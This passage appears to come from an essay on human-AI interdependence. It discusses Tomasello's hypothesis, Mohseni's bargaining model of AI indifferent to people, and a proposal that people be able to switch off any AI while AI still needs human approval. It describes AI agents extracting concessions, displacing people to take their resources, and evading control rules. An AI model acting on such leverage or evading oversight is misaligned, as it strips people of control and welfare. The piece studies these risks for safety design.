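Kulveit and colleagues' argument relies on the general idea that those who need each other treat each other well. According to the psychologist Michael Tomasello's interdependence hypothesis, an evolutionary version of this idea, human cooperation grew out of foraging that our ancestors could not do alone. Anyone who needed a partner for future hunts had a stake in that partner's health.

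For example, suppose a helper gives up 2 units of benefit so that a partner gains 10. If the helper can expect to get back 30 per cent of the partner's gain through future hunts, helping returns 3 units and is worthwhile. If other partners are easy to find, the helper might expect to get back only 10 per cent, or 1 unit, and helping is not worthwhile. In an experiment by Tomasello's group, three-year-olds shared rewards more equally when they had worked together to get them than when the rewards were a windfall. Chimpanzees showed no such difference.

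The hypothesis fits partners of roughly equal strength who can each look for someone else. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, examines what happens when one side is much stronger. People and an AI divide one unit of resources. Let θ be the fraction of its output that the AI could produce without people, and let x be the share that people must receive to be as well off as they were before AI. An AI that does not care about people will give up at most 1 − θ, which is what their help is worth to it. Provided that keeping people at work takes no more than x, trade can leave both sides better off only if

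θ < 1 − x.

If AI makes resources four times as productive in human hands, people need only a quarter of them to produce as much as before. Trade can then benefit both sides until the AI can produce three quarters of its output without people. This threshold does not depend on how capable the AI is, because greater capability raises the value of cooperating and of working alone in the same proportion.

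People may end up worse off than before AI even if the AI depends on them completely. Suppose the AI can produce nothing without people but needs to leave them only a tenth of the resources to keep them working, and that people would lose half of what they had before AI if relations broke down. If the AI has all the bargaining power, people get the tenth. In Mohseni's units, this is worth 0.33 to them, compared with 0.63 before AI and 0.32 after a breakdown. They would have been much better off without the AI from the start, but now they are slightly better off staying than leaving. As in Halpern's bargaining example, being absent from the start has a very different effect from leaving midway.

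People also lose their leverage if the AI can make them compete with each other. Mohseni proves that if several identical groups can supply what the AI needs, each gets only what it would have had without a deal. So an AI may need people as a group and still give them very little unless they bargain together.

Partners have sometimes disappeared or declined in number once they were no longer needed. The single-celled organism *Monocercomonoides* lost its mitochondrion, the part of the cell that usually supplies energy, after it acquired another way to do one of the mitochondrion's essential jobs. The United States lost most of its horses and mules after tractors and motor vehicles took over their work.

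An agent that no longer needs people can leave them alone if it wants nothing they have, and Mohseni accepts that they would then keep what they had. The danger comes from an agent that wants their land, energy or materials and does not care what happens to them. Mohseni also assumes, without proving it, that AI will need people less as it becomes more capable, but new kinds of work that only people can do might keep it dependent. Mutual need gives a stronger party a reason to keep its partner going, but that falls well short of a reason to treat the partner well.

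### AI agents that can go, and people who cannot

One way to use these results is to make the dependence deliberately unequal. People should be able to remove any AI agent without harm to themselves, while the AI agents should be unable to do without people. In the symbols of the opening section, let N contain a set H of people and a set of AI agents. The first half of the requirement is that

v(h, N − a) ≥ s(h) for every AI agent a and every person h.

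The first half of the condition uses the version in which everyone still succeeds, because the no-loss version would exclude most useful AI agents. The second half requires the AI agents' common goal to fail in N − H, the system without people.

Robustness to removal needs to cover more than one agent at a time. If a thousand agents run on the same model and the model turns out to be dangerous, people have to switch them all off together. A hospital that can keep running without any one of its AI agents is still not robust if it can't run without all the agents that share a model. It needs staff or agents on a different model to take over.

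The second half concerns people as a group, and it should not make any one person necessary. The cryptologists lost their election result because they needed all three trustees. If an AI system needs approval from any five of nine people before a major decision, no one person can stop the decision by refusing or falling ill, but the system still cannot make it without people.

The strongest reason for the first half is that people who depend on an AI agent may hesitate to switch it off, even when it misbehaves. An agent that nobody can do without could also demand almost anything in return for its work. The second half gives people leverage over whatever remains. Mohseni recommends that people keep the ability to penalize AI systems, and secure commitments about the future while they can still halt the move to more independent AI.

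Both halves have drawbacks. Spare staff and spare systems are expensive, and, as in the shared task with more contributors than it needs, nobody has a selfish reason to provide a spare that is unlikely to be used. Requiring human approval slows decisions. Kulveit and colleagues favour mandatory human oversight of critical decisions and limits on what AI systems may own, but they expect such measures to be mostly stopgaps. The more value a rule gives up, the more tempting it is to evade, and countries that adopt it may fall behind those that do not. This is Critch's bargaining problem again, so the second half probably needs an international agreement to last.

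A need for people that exists only because of a rule is also weaker than one that exists because people can do something AI cannot. If AI agents could carry on without the five signatures, someone has to enforce the rule. Mohseni points out that if the enforcer is an AI, people are safe only if that AI cares about them. The signatures may also become a formality if the signatories no longer understand what they are approving.

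*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* makes the more basic objection that people are often selfish and incompetent, so refusing to hand decisions over to a well-aligned AI could be a grave mistake. This would be a good reason to relax the second half once there was strong evidence that an AI was aligned. It is a weaker reason before then, because people who give up their place too soon may be unable to get it back, whereas those who keep it too long can still give it up later. But waiting also does harm if people die of diseases that a faster system would have cured.

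The second half is also harder to check than the first. A hospital or an electricity company can switch off each AI system in a drill and see whether people still get what they need, but nobody can remove all the people to see how the AI agents perform without them. Mohseni suggests tracking how much of the labour, chips and power that AI systems use still requires people, which would at least show whether the second half was becoming harder to maintain.
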